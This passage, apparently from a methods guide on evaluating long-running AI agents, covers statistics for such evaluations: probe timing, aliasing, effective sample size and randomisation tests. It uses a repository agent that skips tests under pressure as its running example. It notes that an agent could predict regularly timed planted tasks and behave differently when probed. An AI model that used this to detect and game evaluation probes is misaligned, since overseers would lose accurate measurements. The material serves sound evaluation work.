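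There was also no peak at 24 hours, although the suggested cause, server load, follows a daily cycle. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that the daily rhythm changes over the week, which would produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours. The observed peak at 21.0 hours fits this well, and the one at 30.9 hours fits less well. However, if the rhythm were only weaker at weekends, there would still be a peak at 24 hours, at least as strong as those beside it. That peak would disappear only if the rhythm reversed on some days, so that good hours became bad ones.

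Their explanation of the 9.6-hour peak contains an arithmetic error. They attribute it to a 12-hour rhythm that changes over the week, and say that such a rhythm would produce peaks at 10.6 and 9.2 hours. The correct periods are 11.2 and 12.9 hours, and neither is close to 9.6.

Even if the shorter cycles are real, their length is uncertain. Sampling every three hours gives eight samples a day, so the Nyquist limit is four cycles a day. The 8.6-hour peak corresponds to 2.79 cycles a day, but a 4.6-hour cycle, at 5.21 cycles a day, would have produced the same samples because 8 − 5.21 is also 2.79. Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge the risk of aliasing and recommend measuring at least hourly in future. They also note that they tested only one kind of task on one model.

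*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, and it found that the time of day and day of the week had almost no effect on accuracy. The researchers recorded the times of 50,173 answers from seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems between March and May 2026. After accounting for the question and whether it was asked through the chatbot or the provider's API, the hour of day explained at most an extra 0.11% of the variance in correctness for any system, and the day of the week at most 0.04%.

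These percentages refer to single answers, whereas the 20% for GPT-4o refers to averages of ten. Converted to single answers, that 20% becomes about 2%, still nearly 20 times the highest figure in the later study. The comparison is only rough because Wang and colleagues used many questions that the models nearly always answered correctly, which left less variation for time to explain. They also tested hours and weekdays separately, so they could have missed a daily rhythm that changes over the week.

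Schmalbach quotes a September 2025 statement in which Anthropic said it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It also described three infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse over several weeks. Faults like these could look like drift in a long run even if the agent's own history had no effect.

A daily cycle in the quality of hosted models is therefore unproven, and if one exists it is probably small. Researchers working with the repository agent have more reason to worry about the daily work schedules of the people around it.

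### Conditions locked to a cycle

Conditions can fall in step with a cycle as easily as probes can. Suppose that the researchers send the hurrying messages from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., when a real manager might send them, and use the nights as the calm condition. Hurrying lowers testing by 10 points at any hour. With the daily cycle from the earlier example, an agent under no pressure would test about 74% of its merges by day and 86% by night. The estimate then includes the whole difference between day and night:

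estimate = true effect + (day average − night average) = −10 + (74 − 86) = −22 points

If the researchers instead hurry the agent only at night, the estimate is −10 + (86 − 74) = +2 points, and pressure appears to help slightly. Using each arrangement in half the runs would remove this error, because −22 and +2 average to the true effect of −10.

The daily cycle causes this error because the conditions also repeat every 24 hours. An 8-hour cycle causes it too, because each 12-hour block contains one and a half cycles, and the extra half always falls in opposite parts of the cycle for the two conditions. A 12-hour cycle cancels out because each block contains one complete cycle.

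With one-day blocks, each condition covers all hours of the day, but longer cycles can still bias the comparison. If the researchers hurry the agent on odd-numbered days and a maintenance job slows the test server on even-numbered days, the job's effect will look like an effect of not hurrying the agent. With five-day blocks and a Monday start, the first block has no weekend days and the second has two. A crossover with equal numbers of runs in each order removes the effect of that difference, like any other period effect, but only if every run starts on the same day of the week.

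*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) reports an experiment with this problem. The paper studies an attack that extracts information from the response times of a shared language-model server. The experiment tested eight levels of load one after another over about two and a half hours, later in the day than the paper's previous experiments. Even without added load, the attack's signal was much weaker than before, possibly because other customers were using the server more at that hour. Changes in their use could also have caused the differences between the eight levels.

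In their next experiment, the researchers interleaved the conditions over 15 rounds. A gradual change during the day would then appear as a trend within each condition, separate from the difference between conditions. A fixed order can still coincide with a cycle that lasts exactly one round, so shuffling the order within each round is safer.

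## How should probe times be chosen?

Irregular timing keeps probes from repeatedly landing at the same point in a cycle, but it can bunch them or leave long stretches of a run unprobed. Schedules differ in how well they avoid each of these problems.

### Four schedules

Suppose the researchers want to give the repository agent 20 planted tasks in ten days, one every 12 hours on average. They divide the run into 20 half-days, which start at midnight and noon.

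In a **fixed grid**, researchers space probes at one repeated interval. If they start at 6 a.m. and probe every 12 hours, the probes fall at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. every day.

A **jittered grid** starts from the same times and moves each one by its own random amount, here up to three hours earlier or later.

A **stratified** schedule sets one random probe time in each interval. For each half-day, the researchers draw a random number between 0 and 1 and multiply it by 12 to get the number of hours after midnight or noon.

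A **Poisson** schedule has independent random gaps between probes. The researchers draw a random number U between 0 and 1, wait −12 × ln(U) hours, send a probe and draw again. A U of 0.5 gives a wait of 8.3 hours, and a U of 0.95 gives 37 minutes. Short gaps are the most common, but gaps have no maximum length.

Suppose also that the agent's testing rate rises and falls smoothly between 70% and 90% every 12 hours, in step with compaction. These figures are invented.

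| Schedule | Possible gaps | Gaps under two hours | Half-days without a probe | Largest bias from the 12-hour cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 12 hours | None | None | 10 points |
| Jittered grid | 6 to 18 hours | None | None | 6.4 points |
| Stratified | 0 to 24 hours | 1.4% | None | 0 |
| Poisson | Any length | 15% | 37% | 0 |

Jitter helps because it averages the cycle over a window around each grid time. If the window is J hours wide and the cycle lasts P hours, the share of the bias that remains is

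sin(πJ/P) / (πJ/P)

Jittering probes within a six-hour window leaves 64% of the bias, and a one-hour window leaves 99%, so moving probes by a few minutes barely reduces it. When the window is as wide as the whole interval, the jittered grid becomes a stratified schedule and the bias disappears.

Stratified times also work fairly well when the interval doesn't match the cycle. In the earlier example, probes every 23 hours made a daily cycle look like a drift of almost 20 points. One random time in each 23-hour interval would reduce that drift to less than 1 point on average. Cycles somewhat longer than the interval are harder to remove. If researchers used half-day intervals and analysed the probes by interval number, an 18-hour cycle would still look like a 36-hour cycle at about two-fifths of its true strength. They should therefore use the exact times in the analysis.

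Timing bias matters most in studies with many runs, because adding runs reduces random error but not the bias. Each planted task gives one yes-or-no result, so if the agent tests 80% of the time, a rate estimated from 20 tasks in one run has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Over 20 such runs, the standard error can fall to about 2 points, well below a bias of 6 or 10 points. Starting a fixed grid at a random hour in each run would turn the bias into variation between runs, which averages out.

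The schedules also differ in how easily an agent could predict the next probe. On a fixed grid, an agent may be able to predict it after seeing three odd requests at 6 a.m. A stratified schedule puts exactly one probe in each half-day, so once a probe has come, there won't be another until the next half-day, and if none has come by 11 a.m., one must come before noon. On a Poisson schedule, the chance of a probe in the next hour is always 8%, regardless of when earlier probes came.

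### The case for Poisson timing

Internet engineers have a similar problem when they measure a network by sending small packets of data through it. These probe packets wait in the same queues as ordinary traffic, so they slow the network down.

*Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (RFC 2330; Paxson, Almes and colleagues, 1998) gives three reasons to avoid probing at regular intervals. If the network has a cycle of its own, the probes may observe only part of it. Someone who can predict the probes can make the network perform well just when they arrive. Regular disturbances can also push a network into a rhythm that greatly magnifies their individual effects.

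The last of these could happen in an agent too. If a probe at 9 a.m. every day makes the agent more careful for a few hours, the probe itself creates a daily cycle in how careful the agent is. Because the probes are evenly spaced, researchers can't find out how long the effect lasts. If the gaps vary, they can compare probes that closely follow another probe with probes that don't.

Paxson and colleagues generally prefer Poisson times, which avoid all three problems. They acknowledge that irregular times make cycles harder to analyze and that Poisson gaps are sometimes very long. Drawing each gap uniformly at random between zero and a maximum would prevent long gaps, but the next probe becomes predictable as the maximum approaches. They also note that starting each wait only after the previous probe finishes delays all later probes. Calculating all the times in advance avoids this delay,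 which matters for an agent that may spend an hour on a planted task.

Roughan's *A Comparison of Poisson and Uniform Sampling for Active Measurements* found that Poisson timing is somewhat less accurate than a fixed grid with the same number of probes, but that changes in network load affect accuracy much more. Irregular times can, however, reveal cycles that are too fast for a fixed grid with the same average interval to detect.

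In practice, the choice between Poisson and regular probe times may make little difference. In each of hundreds of sessions, Tariq, Dhamdhere and colleagues (2005), in *Poisson versus periodic path probing (or, does PASTA matter?)*, sent 600 probes on each schedule over the same internet connection at the same time. The median round-trip times from the two schedules were within 1% of each other in about 85% of sessions, and never more than 4% apart. A test for any difference between the two sets of times was significant at the 10% level in 5 to 10% of sessions, about as often as expected by chance.

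Tariq and colleagues did not know the true values, so both schedules could have been wrong in the same way. They also warn that regular probes can miss bursts much shorter than the interval between them. Their result only weakly supports using a fixed grid with agents. Traffic from many users tends to blur any cycle in a network, but office hours, timers and compactions can create cycles in a single agent's run. Researchers may also have 20 probes per run instead of 600.

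### What Poisson timing can't fix

The usual argument for Poisson probes relies on a theorem called "Poisson arrivals see time averages", or PASTA. Myers explains in *CS 547 Lecture 11* that a Poisson arrival is like an observation of the system at a random moment. For example, if a server is busy 70% of the time, 70% of Poisson arrivals will occur while it is busy in the long run.

Baccelli, Machiraju and colleagues (2006), in *The Role of PASTA in Network Measurement*, argue that the theorem is much less useful for probing than engineers had assumed. In their simulations of a simple queue, probes that took up no capacity gave the right average delay under all five schedules they tried, including a regular one. When the probes took up capacity, only the Poisson schedule remained unbiased, but it measured the delay in a network that contained the probes.

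The delay with probes can be far from the delay without them. In one simple queue model, the average delay is the processing time divided by the share of time the queue is idle. If processing takes 1 millisecond and the queue is busy half the time, the delay is 2 milliseconds. If probes raise the busy share to 75%, the delay becomes 4 milliseconds, which Poisson probes will measure accurately.

The same is true of questions to an agent. In the earlier invented example, hurried agents tested 91% of their merges when they got a morning question and 62% when they didn't. No choice of question times can recover the 62%. Baccelli and colleagues prove that the distortion vanishes as probes become rarer, but only for systems in which the effect of each probe wears off, which excludes an agent that writes a permanent note after the first question.

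The theorem also fails if the probe times depend on what the system is doing. This can happen by accident, because a harness can usually add a message only between steps. Suppose that on day nine the agent runs the full tests 16 times and waits 50 minutes for the results each time. It spends more than 13 hours of the day waiting, so over half of the randomly timed questions would reach it just as a test run finished, when it is probably most aware of testing. A harness that holds questions until the agent is idle would cause a similar bias.

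Researchers should log when they scheduled each probe, when the harness sent it and when the model first received it. Paxson and colleagues recommend a similar check for network measurements, because the actual times may not be random even when the planned times are.

Finally, PASTA does not guarantee precise estimates. When Baccelli and colleagues simulated traffic with persistent busy spells, regular probes gave less variable estimates than Poisson probes. Two Poisson probes sometimes fall within the same busy spell, and the second then adds little information. Two planted tasks an hour apart would have the same weakness if both fell during the same difficult repair.

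### Minimum gaps and fast patterns

A minimum gap between inline probes gives each probe's effect time to fade before the next probe, but detecting fast patterns requires some probes to be close together.

Engineers call a sampling schedule alias-free if processes with different mixtures of cycles always produce samples with different correlations. Poisson sampling is alias-free because gaps of every length eventually occur. But Srivastava and Sengupta (2010) proved in *Effect of inter-sample spacing constraint on spectrum estimation with irregular sampling* that no random schedule is alias-free for all possible processes if successive samples must be at least some fixed time apart.

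The proof uses pairs of processes that differ only over times shorter than the minimum gap between probes. Suppose the gap is four hours. One agent has brief careless spells, and the correlation between its behaviour at two moments falls steadily, reaching zero when they are one hour apart. In another agent, the correlation takes three hours to reach zero. Both agents test equally often and vary equally overall. Probes at least four hours apart are uncorrelated in both agents, so their correlations can't distinguish the two, however many probes there are.

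This result concerns patterns over time, so researchers who only want the average testing rate can still set a minimum gap between probes. Baccelli and colleagues recommend random gaps with a minimum as the default instead of Poisson timing. They give the example of drawing each gap uniformly between 90% and 110% of the average gap, which prevents a long series of probes from staying in step with a cycle.

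That example would not work in a ten-day run. With an average gap of 12 hours, the 20th probe would typically be only about three hours off a fixed grid, so a 12-hour cycle could still cause a large bias. Drawing each gap uniformly at random between 4 and 20 hours keeps the four-hour minimum, and the probe times stop lining up with such a cycle after two or three probes.

Regular probes every four hours are enough to identify the cycles in an agent's behaviour if all of them are longer than eight hours. Srivastava and Sengupta also proved that, with unlimited data, certain random schedules with a minimum gap between probes can identify cycles of any speed up to a known limit, however high that limit is. But they knew of no method guaranteed to find the right answer from such samples, and a common method produced false peaks in their simulations with 1,000 samples.

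Researchers can study faster patterns without putting inline probes close together. Logs record every merge, and probes of forked copies need no gap between them because no copy sees another's question. If the pattern follows the clock or the time since compaction, researchers can also spread the probes across several runs. Each run has widely spaced probes at different times from the other runs, and the combined probes cover every hour. This doesn't help with a cycle that starts at an unpredictable point in each run.

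Randomizing probe times while keeping a minimum gap and a fixed number of probes is difficult. In *Generation and Analysis of Constrained Random Sampling Patterns*, Pierzchlewski and Arildsen (2018) found that ordinary jittered schedules usually broke such rules when the random shifts were large. Schedules with very small shifts followed the rules but were much less random. Their algorithm chooses times one after another, limiting each choice to times that keep the minimum gap and leave room for the remaining probes.

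### Probes triggered by events

A harness can also send a probe whenever a particular event occurs, such as a compaction or a merge. These probes estimate how the agent behaves at those moments. Suppose the harness compacts the history every six hours, and the agent tests 90% of its merges in the hour after each compaction and 72% in the other five hours. Probes triggered by compaction would give an estimate of 90%, which is correct for that first hour, but the average over the whole run is 75%.

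Event-triggered probes are useful because random probes seldom catch a brief state. Only one in six would fall in the hour after a compaction. But researchers also need random probes at other times, or they won't know whether 90% is unusual. Even then, a difference between the two sets of probes doesn't prove that compaction made the agent more careful, because long jobs fill the context window, and the work that follows a compaction may therefore differ from other work.

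Triggers can also bias a comparison between conditions. If hurried agents merge more often, probing after every merge gives them more probes and therefore more reminders. An agent may also learn that an odd request follows every merge.

Sending a probe after only a random fraction of events makes the probes harder to predict. Paxson and colleagues call this geometric sampling, and it gives an unbiased sample of the events if each has the same chance of selection. The events without a probe also serve as a comparison group for measuring how a probe affects what the agent does next. The number of probes would still depend on the number of merges, so the researchers might set the same daily limit for both conditions.

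Researchers estimate a different average when they sample events than when they sample times. Tariq and colleagues explain that the share of Poisson probes that are lost in a network estimates the share of time a queue is full. The share of ordinary packets that are lost can be higher, because packets come in bursts that fill the queue and keep arriving while it is full.

In the earlier example of a daily cycle, the repository agent tests about 74% of its merges by day and 86% by night. Suppose it makes 15 of its 20 daily merges by day. Probes at random times weight day and night equally, giving an estimate of 80%. But the researchers chose to measure the share of merges tested, which is 77%.

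### When fixed checkpoints work

Fixed probe times are reasonable if probes don't change the agent and the researchers control what happens between them. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested how well agents remember facts from a long series of conversations. Most of their histories had 50 sessions, with questions after sessions 8, 12, 16, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50. They froze the agent's memory during questioning, or used a copy if lookups would change the memory, so no question could affect a later answer.

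Every agent faced the same history at the same checkpoint, so the results are easy to compare. Zhu and colleagues also matched questions about facts that kept changing, such as the user's current coworking space, with similar questions about facts that never changed, such as the user's nutritionist. In one test with 200 sessions, an agent that searched its stored conversations gave the current value only 32% of the time when a fact had gone through 30 versions. It answered at least 96% of the questions about unchanging facts correctly, so the length of the history and the form of the question can't explain most of the errors.

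After session 30, they also replaced the model that maintained the memory, and compared the result with a control run that had the same history but kept the original model. Without the control, they could have mistaken ordinary forgetting for an effect of the new model.

Fixed checkpoints can still miss what happens between them. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept a notebook that had 71 notes at session 20. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. The notebook grew back to 28 notes at session 30 and 74 at session 40. Checkpoints every 20 sessions would have shown only a change from 71 notes to 74. Random checkpoints could also have missed the drop, but a log of every update would have recorded it.

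### A schedule for the repository agent

For 20 inline planted tasks in a ten-day run, a stratified schedule is probably the best compromise. It places one task in each half-day, avoids most aliasing and puts far fewer pairs of tasks close together than Poisson timing does. In one draw, the first random number was 0.219, which puts the first task 2.63 hours after midnight.

| Day | Midnight to noon | Noon to midnight |
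|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:38 a.m. | 12:34 p.m. |
| 2 | 8:09 a.m. | 8:09 p.m. |
| 3 | 11:13 a.m. | 4:36 p.m. |
| 4 | 6:14 a.m. | 9:58 p.m. |
| 5 | 12:25 a.m. | 12:38 p.m. |
| 6 | 6:21 a.m. | 8:03 p.m. |
| 7 | 12:06 a.m. | 4:36 p.m. |
| 8 | 12:48 a.m. | 5:01 p.m. |
| 9 | 8:14 a.m. | 7:04 p.m. |
| 10 | 11:10 a.m. | 10:09 p.m. |

The longest gap between probes is 19 hours and 35 minutes, and the shortest, between days four and five, is 2 hours and 27 minutes. At each probe time, the harness adds a planted task to the agent's queue of requests. The researchers keep the schedule where the agent can't read it, and log when the agent starts each task. If the agent makes more merges in some half-days than in others, the researchers weight each result by the number of ordinary merges in that half-day.

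Probe times are drawn separately for each pair of runs, but the hurried and calm runs within a pair share the same times, so any timing effect that is the same in both runs cancels out when they are compared.

The short gaps are worth keeping at first. About 6% of gaps will be under four hours, which gives roughly 21 such gaps across 20 runs if probe times are drawn separately for each run. That is enough to detect a large effect of one planted task on the next, but not a small one.

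If there is such an effect, the researchers can reject any schedule that puts two planted tasks less than four hours apart and draw again. About one schedule in three will pass. Rejection makes times close to noon and midnight about a third less likely than others, so the boundaries between intervals should fall at different hours in different runs. Drawing times only from the first eight hours of each half-day would be simpler, but with fixed boundaries the agent would never get a planted task between 8 a.m. and noon or between 8 p.m. and midnight.

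## How much evidence does a long run contain, and how should it be analysed?

Researchers can take as many measurements as they like during a ten-day run, but much of each one repeats what earlier measurements showed. Suppose that every hour they ask a forked copy of the repository agent how it will handle its next merge, and score the answer for caution from 0 to 100. If they analyse the resulting 240 scores as independent observations, they will be far too confident in the result.

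### Correlated measurements

An agent that is careless at 2 p.m. is probably still careless at 3 p.m., because its history and notes have hardly changed. Let φ be the correlation between one score and the next. If the correlation falls to φ² for scores two hours apart, φ³ for three hours, and so on, then the average of n scores is about as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective sample size = n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

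With φ = 0.9, 240 scores are equivalent to about 13 independent scores (240 × 0.1/1.9) for estimating the run's average. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of that average is 2.8 points, whereas the usual formula for independent data gives 0.6.

| Correlation between neighbours | Effective sample size of 240 scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 42 |
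| 0.9 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 6 |

Asking more often barely helps. Scores taken every half hour would have a correlation of about 0.95, so 480 of them would still be equivalent to about 13 independent scores. Asking every six hours would give 40 scores, equivalent to 12 independent ones. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses the same formula to make datasets comparable. Matching 2,000 independent observations takes 3,000 values when φ is 0.2 and 18,000 when φ is 0.8.

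The formula is an approximation for long series. According to its documentation, NCL, a programming language for climate data, uses the formula for series of at least 50 values and a more complicated one for shorter series. The NCL function also returns the full sample size whenever the estimated correlation is not significant. This is risky with short series, because a weak test can easily miss a real correlation, just as it can miss carryover.

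For other patterns of correlation, *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) gives a general version:

effective sample size = n/[1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) × ρₖ]

ρₖ is the correlation between measurements k steps apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. This version suits planted tasks, which give only yes-or-no results. Suppose the agent's chance of testing averages 80%, varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and has an hour-to-hour correlation of 0.9. Most of the variation in single results is then chance, which neighbouring results don't share, so ρₖ is only about 0.06 × 0.9ᵏ. Hourly tasks given to forked copies would give about as much information as 115 independent tasks, and the standard error would be 3.7 percentage points instead of 2.6.

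### Why more probes can't replace more runs

The effective sample size describes how well researchers know the average of one run, but another run of the same agent may have a different average. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts by agents at a set of coding tasks. A model's success rate, estimated from one attempt per task, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempts the researchers used. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and led to different solutions. In a ten-day run, an early divergence, such as one careless note, has much longer to affect what the agent does.

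If B is the variance between runs, W the variance within a run, and m the effective number of measurements per run, then the average over R runs has

variance = B/R + W/(R × m)

Adding probes raises m, up to a limit, which reduces only the second term. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point about benchmarks, where repeating each task reduces variation within tasks but not between them. In an invented example, the standard deviation is 8 points between runs and 10 within a run, φ is 0.9 for hourly scores, and researchers can collect 240 scores.

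| Runs | Scores per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 8.5 points |
| 4 | 60 | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 12 | 1.9 points |

Even with a perfectly measured average from a single run, the standard error would be 8 points. The 20 runs give more precision, but they take 20 times as much run time.

Counting correlated measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls a single network simulation run that records a million packets "one experimental unit, observed a million times". It recommends reducing each independent run to one number and doing the statistics on those numbers.

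How many runs are enough depends on how noisy they are. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates this from the intraclass correlation (ICC), which in its case is the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences between agent configurations. The same share for averages of n runs is

n × ICC/[1 + (n − 1) × ICC]

With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.4, the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.77, and the average of six has a reliability of 0.8. Researchers need pilot runs to estimate the ICC, because it is hard to guess how much scores vary between tasks compared with between repeated runs of the same task. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, scores on all nine measures varied more between repeated attempts at the same scenario than between scenarios.

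### Agents that talk to each other

Studies of several agents can make the same mistake by counting agents instead of groups. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether clones of one model change when they interact. Each run had eight clones of Qwen3-122B, identical except that half got one private briefing about how a committee should divide its budget and half got another. In some runs, the clones then discussed the budget for 30 rounds with others who had the same briefing, and in other runs there was no discussion.

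Before and after, every clone took a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets. The researchers added up how far its scores on five traits had moved, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In two budget scenarios, the total change was 1.68 and 1.63 points with discussion, and 0.76 and 0.71 without. The difference is about 0.9 points in both scenarios, or 0.18 per trait.

Zheng and colleagues averaged across the eight clones in each run and compared eight runs with discussion to five without. There are 1,287 ways to label eight of 13 runs as the ones with discussion. In the first scenario, only the actual labelling gave a difference as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the second scenario, it is 0.0039.

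The results support a smaller role for social interaction than the title suggests. In other runs, clones wrote about the budget on their own, with as many model calls as in the discussions, and moved by 1.45 and 1.43 points. About three quarters of the extra drift therefore occurred without a partner, and the rest was not significant. Discussion also did not clearly make clones in the same run drift by similar amounts. The ICC, here the share of variance that lies between runs, ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and the highest value came from runs without discussion. With an ICC of 0.13, 40 clones provide about as much information as 21 independent ones.

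Analysing by run was still the right choice. Clones that exchange messages can influence each other, and a sample of so few runs can't show that the influence is negligible. A team of interacting agents therefore counts as one unit, however many members it has. If the repository agent worked in a team of eight, ten such teams would be ten units.

Whether the analysis treats clones or runs as the unit can decide the conclusion. In a smaller experiment without the usual memory system, Zheng and colleagues compared three runs that had briefings and discussion with three that had neither, and found a difference of 1.7 points in one scenario. An analysis of 24 clones per condition gives a p-value of 0.00000006. An analysis by run gives 0.10, the lowest p-value possible with three runs per condition. There are only 20 ways to assign six runs to two conditions, three to each, and swapping the conditions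 always gives an equally extreme difference, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/20. With four runs per condition, there are 70 possible assignments and the p-value can be as low as 0.029.

### Randomisation tests

Relabelling the data in every possible way is the core of the randomisation test, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. For an agent that switches between conditions, it works as follows:

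1. Calculate the difference between the hurried and calm blocks.
2. Draw a new schedule by the same rule that produced the real one, and leave every outcome where it was.
3. Calculate the difference again, using the new labels.
4. Repeat this for every possible schedule, or for a large random sample of them.
5. The p-value is the share of schedules, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

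If the messages had no effect, the agent would have tested the same merges under any schedule, and the real schedule would be one random draw among many. A randomization test remains valid when days are correlated, because it keeps the outcomes in place and varies only the schedule. Correlation makes ordinary t-tests unreliable, because they assume independent data. Time-series models can allow for it, but they need more measurements than most single-case experiments provide, as *Power of a randomization test in a single case multiple baseline AB* explains.

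Suppose the researchers divide one ten-day run into five pairs of days and flip a coin for each pair to decide which day is hurried. The results below are invented.

| Days | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried minus calm, in points | −14 | −9 | −20 | −6 | −11 |

The average difference is −12 points. Swapping the labels within a pair changes the sign of its difference, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments. Only the actual assignment and its exact reverse give an average at least 12 points from zero, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The result isn't significant at the 5% level, even though hurrying did worse in all five pairs. If one pair had gone the other way, the p-value would have been at least 0.125.

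With five pairs, a one-sided test can give a p-value as low as 1/32, or 0.03, but researchers can use it only if they chose the direction beforehand. In a two-sided test, the lowest possible p-value is 0.03 with six pairs (64 assignments) and 0.002 with ten pairs (1,024 assignments). Fitting ten pairs into one run would require half-day blocks, which leave less time for carryover to fade. Two runs with five pairs each also give 1,024 assignments.

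Each simulated schedule must obey every restriction placed on the real one. In *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026), a schedule has to pass a balance check before researchers use it, so each simulated schedule has to pass the same check. Restrictions also reduce the number of possible schedules. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* (Tanious and Onghena, 2019) analyses a woman's mood over six menstrual cycles, three with a hormone and three with a placebo. The original researchers allowed no more than two cycles in a row on the same treatment, which left 14 of the 20 possible orders. The p-value was 11/14, or 0.79, but the lowest possible value was 1/14, or 0.07, so no result could have been significant at the 0.05 level.

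The null hypothesis of these tests, as Bojinov and colleagues define it for switchback experiments, is that every outcome would have been the same under every schedule. This assumes no carryover as well as no immediate effect. A significant result is therefore evidence that the messages had some effect, but it may be carryover from the previous day's messages. The test can also miss a large effect, such as that of a permanent note that lowers testing equally on hurried and calm days.

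Researchers can turn the test into a confidence interval by finding all the constant effects that it does not reject. That interval describes the effect of hurrying only if there is no carryover.

### What a single run can support

Doctors face a similar problem when they want to know which of two treatments works better for one patient. In an N-of-1 trial, the patient gets both treatments several times in random order, often in pairs like those above. Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, shows that the right analysis depends on whether the question concerns the patients in the trial or patients in general.

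His example is a simulated asthma trial with 12 patients and 33 pairs of treatments. To estimate the average effect for these 12 patients, he uses the variation between pairs within each patient, which gives 195 millilitres of extra breath with a standard error of 27. To generalise to other patients, he reduces each patient to one average and analyses the 12 averages, which gives 193 with a standard error of 29. The answers are close because the effect hardly varied between these simulated patients. Even the second analysis understates the uncertainty, since patients in a trial are not a random sample of all patients.

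A single run of the repository agent can provide evidence that hurrying changed the agent's behaviour in that run. It can't show how the agent will respond in the next run, because it contains no information about how much the effect varies between runs. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* likewise describes the result of a randomisation test on one case as a tentative causal inference, not an inference about a population. It also warns that such tests may miss small effects.

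With so few pairs, the choice of test matters a lot. An ordinary t-test on the five differences above gives a p-value of 0.007, compared with 0.0625 from the randomisation test. The t-test's p-value is lower because the test assumes that the differences are independent and normally distributed, and five differences are too few to confirm this. Senn thinks that accepting such assumptions may be the lesser evil when data are scarce, as with rare diseases. When researchers can run an agent again, collecting more runs is usually better than relying on these assumptions.

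Psychologists use a wider range of single-case designs. Tanious and Onghena explain that one switch from calm to hurried is weak evidence because something else may have changed at the same moment. Guidelines in the field call for at least three chances to see the effect, for example by switching from calm to hurried, back to calm and then to hurried again.

Switching back is useless if the effect is permanent. In such cases, psychologists start several people without the treatment, then introduce it at a different time for each and don't withdraw it. Tanious and Onghena describe a trial of video therapy for five people with eating disorders, each of whom began therapy on a different, randomly chosen day from the 15th to the 36th. There are over three million ways to assign those start days. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, only two gave a rise in daily meals at least as large as the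 one observed, so the p-value was 0.002.

This design would suit a repository agent that saves a lasting note or script under pressure. Five runs could start calm, with the pressure beginning on a different day in each run, between day three and day eight. There are 720 ways to assign these start days to the runs. On four or five of the ten days, some runs would be hurried while others were still calm, which helps to separate the effect of the pressure from that of the slowing tests.

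### Mixed models and bootstraps

With many runs, researchers can estimate the effect from all blocks at once by using a mixed model:

share = μ + uᵢ + πⱼ + (τ + vᵢ) × hurried + noise

"Hurried" is one in a hurried block and zero in a calm one. As in the crossover model, μ is the general level of testing, uᵢ is run i's lasting difference from that level, πⱼ is the period effect and τ is the average effect of hurrying. The new term, vᵢ, is the difference between run i's effect and that average. The model treats uᵢ and vᵢ as random draws and estimates how widely they vary. It can also allow for noise that is correlated from one block to the next.

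Many analyses leave out vᵢ. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), which compares finance agents, fits a model in which questions differ in difficulty but the gap between two agents is the same for every question of a given type. Researchers who likewise assumed that the difference between two conditions is the same in every run would wrongly conclude that they could keep learning more about future runs by adding blocks to the same few runs.

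A model can't estimate the spread of vᵢ well from a handful of runs. A simpler method is to calculate one effect for each of the n runs and compare the average with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) does this with tasks in place of runs. In an earlier invented example, hurrying changed testing by −31, −2, −28, −3 and −1 points in five runs. The average is −13, with a 95% confidence interval from −32 to +6.

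The cluster bootstrap is another way to get an interval. Researchers draw five runs at random from the five they have, allowing repeats, and calculate the average effect. They repeat this thousands of times and take the range covering the middle 95% of the averages. They must draw whole runs, with all their blocks and probes, because drawing single probes would treat correlated measurements as independent.

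For the same five effects, the bootstrap gives an interval from about −25 to −2, which excludes zero. This interval is too narrow because the bootstrap treats the five runs as if they were the whole population and doesn't account for how poorly the true spread can be estimated from five runs. With 20 or more runs, the two methods usually agree much better.

### Runs that end early

Some runs stop before day ten, and the condition may be the reason. In an invented example, 14 of 20 hurried runs finish and test 72% of their merges. The other six test only 40% until day four, when an untested merge destroys the main version and ends each run. All 20 calm runs finish and test 81%.

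Hurrying seems to lower testing by 9 points if the researchers exclude the unfinished runs, but the effect is −19 points if they keep every run and use whatever it recorded. Excluding the unfinished runs removes the ones in which hurrying did the most harm. *FORCE-Bench* leaves out missing scores on the assumption that they are rare and come from temporary faults, and Senn assumes that his missing results are uninformative. Neither assumption is safe for an agent that can wreck its own repository.

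The −19 figure is imperfect too, because the six failed runs contribute only their first four days, when the tests were still fast. The researchers can instead calculate limits for the effect. Assuming equal numbers of merges each day, those six agents would have tested 16% of their merges over the ten days if they had tested none from day five on, and 76% if they had tested all of them. The effect is therefore negative, between −26 and −8.

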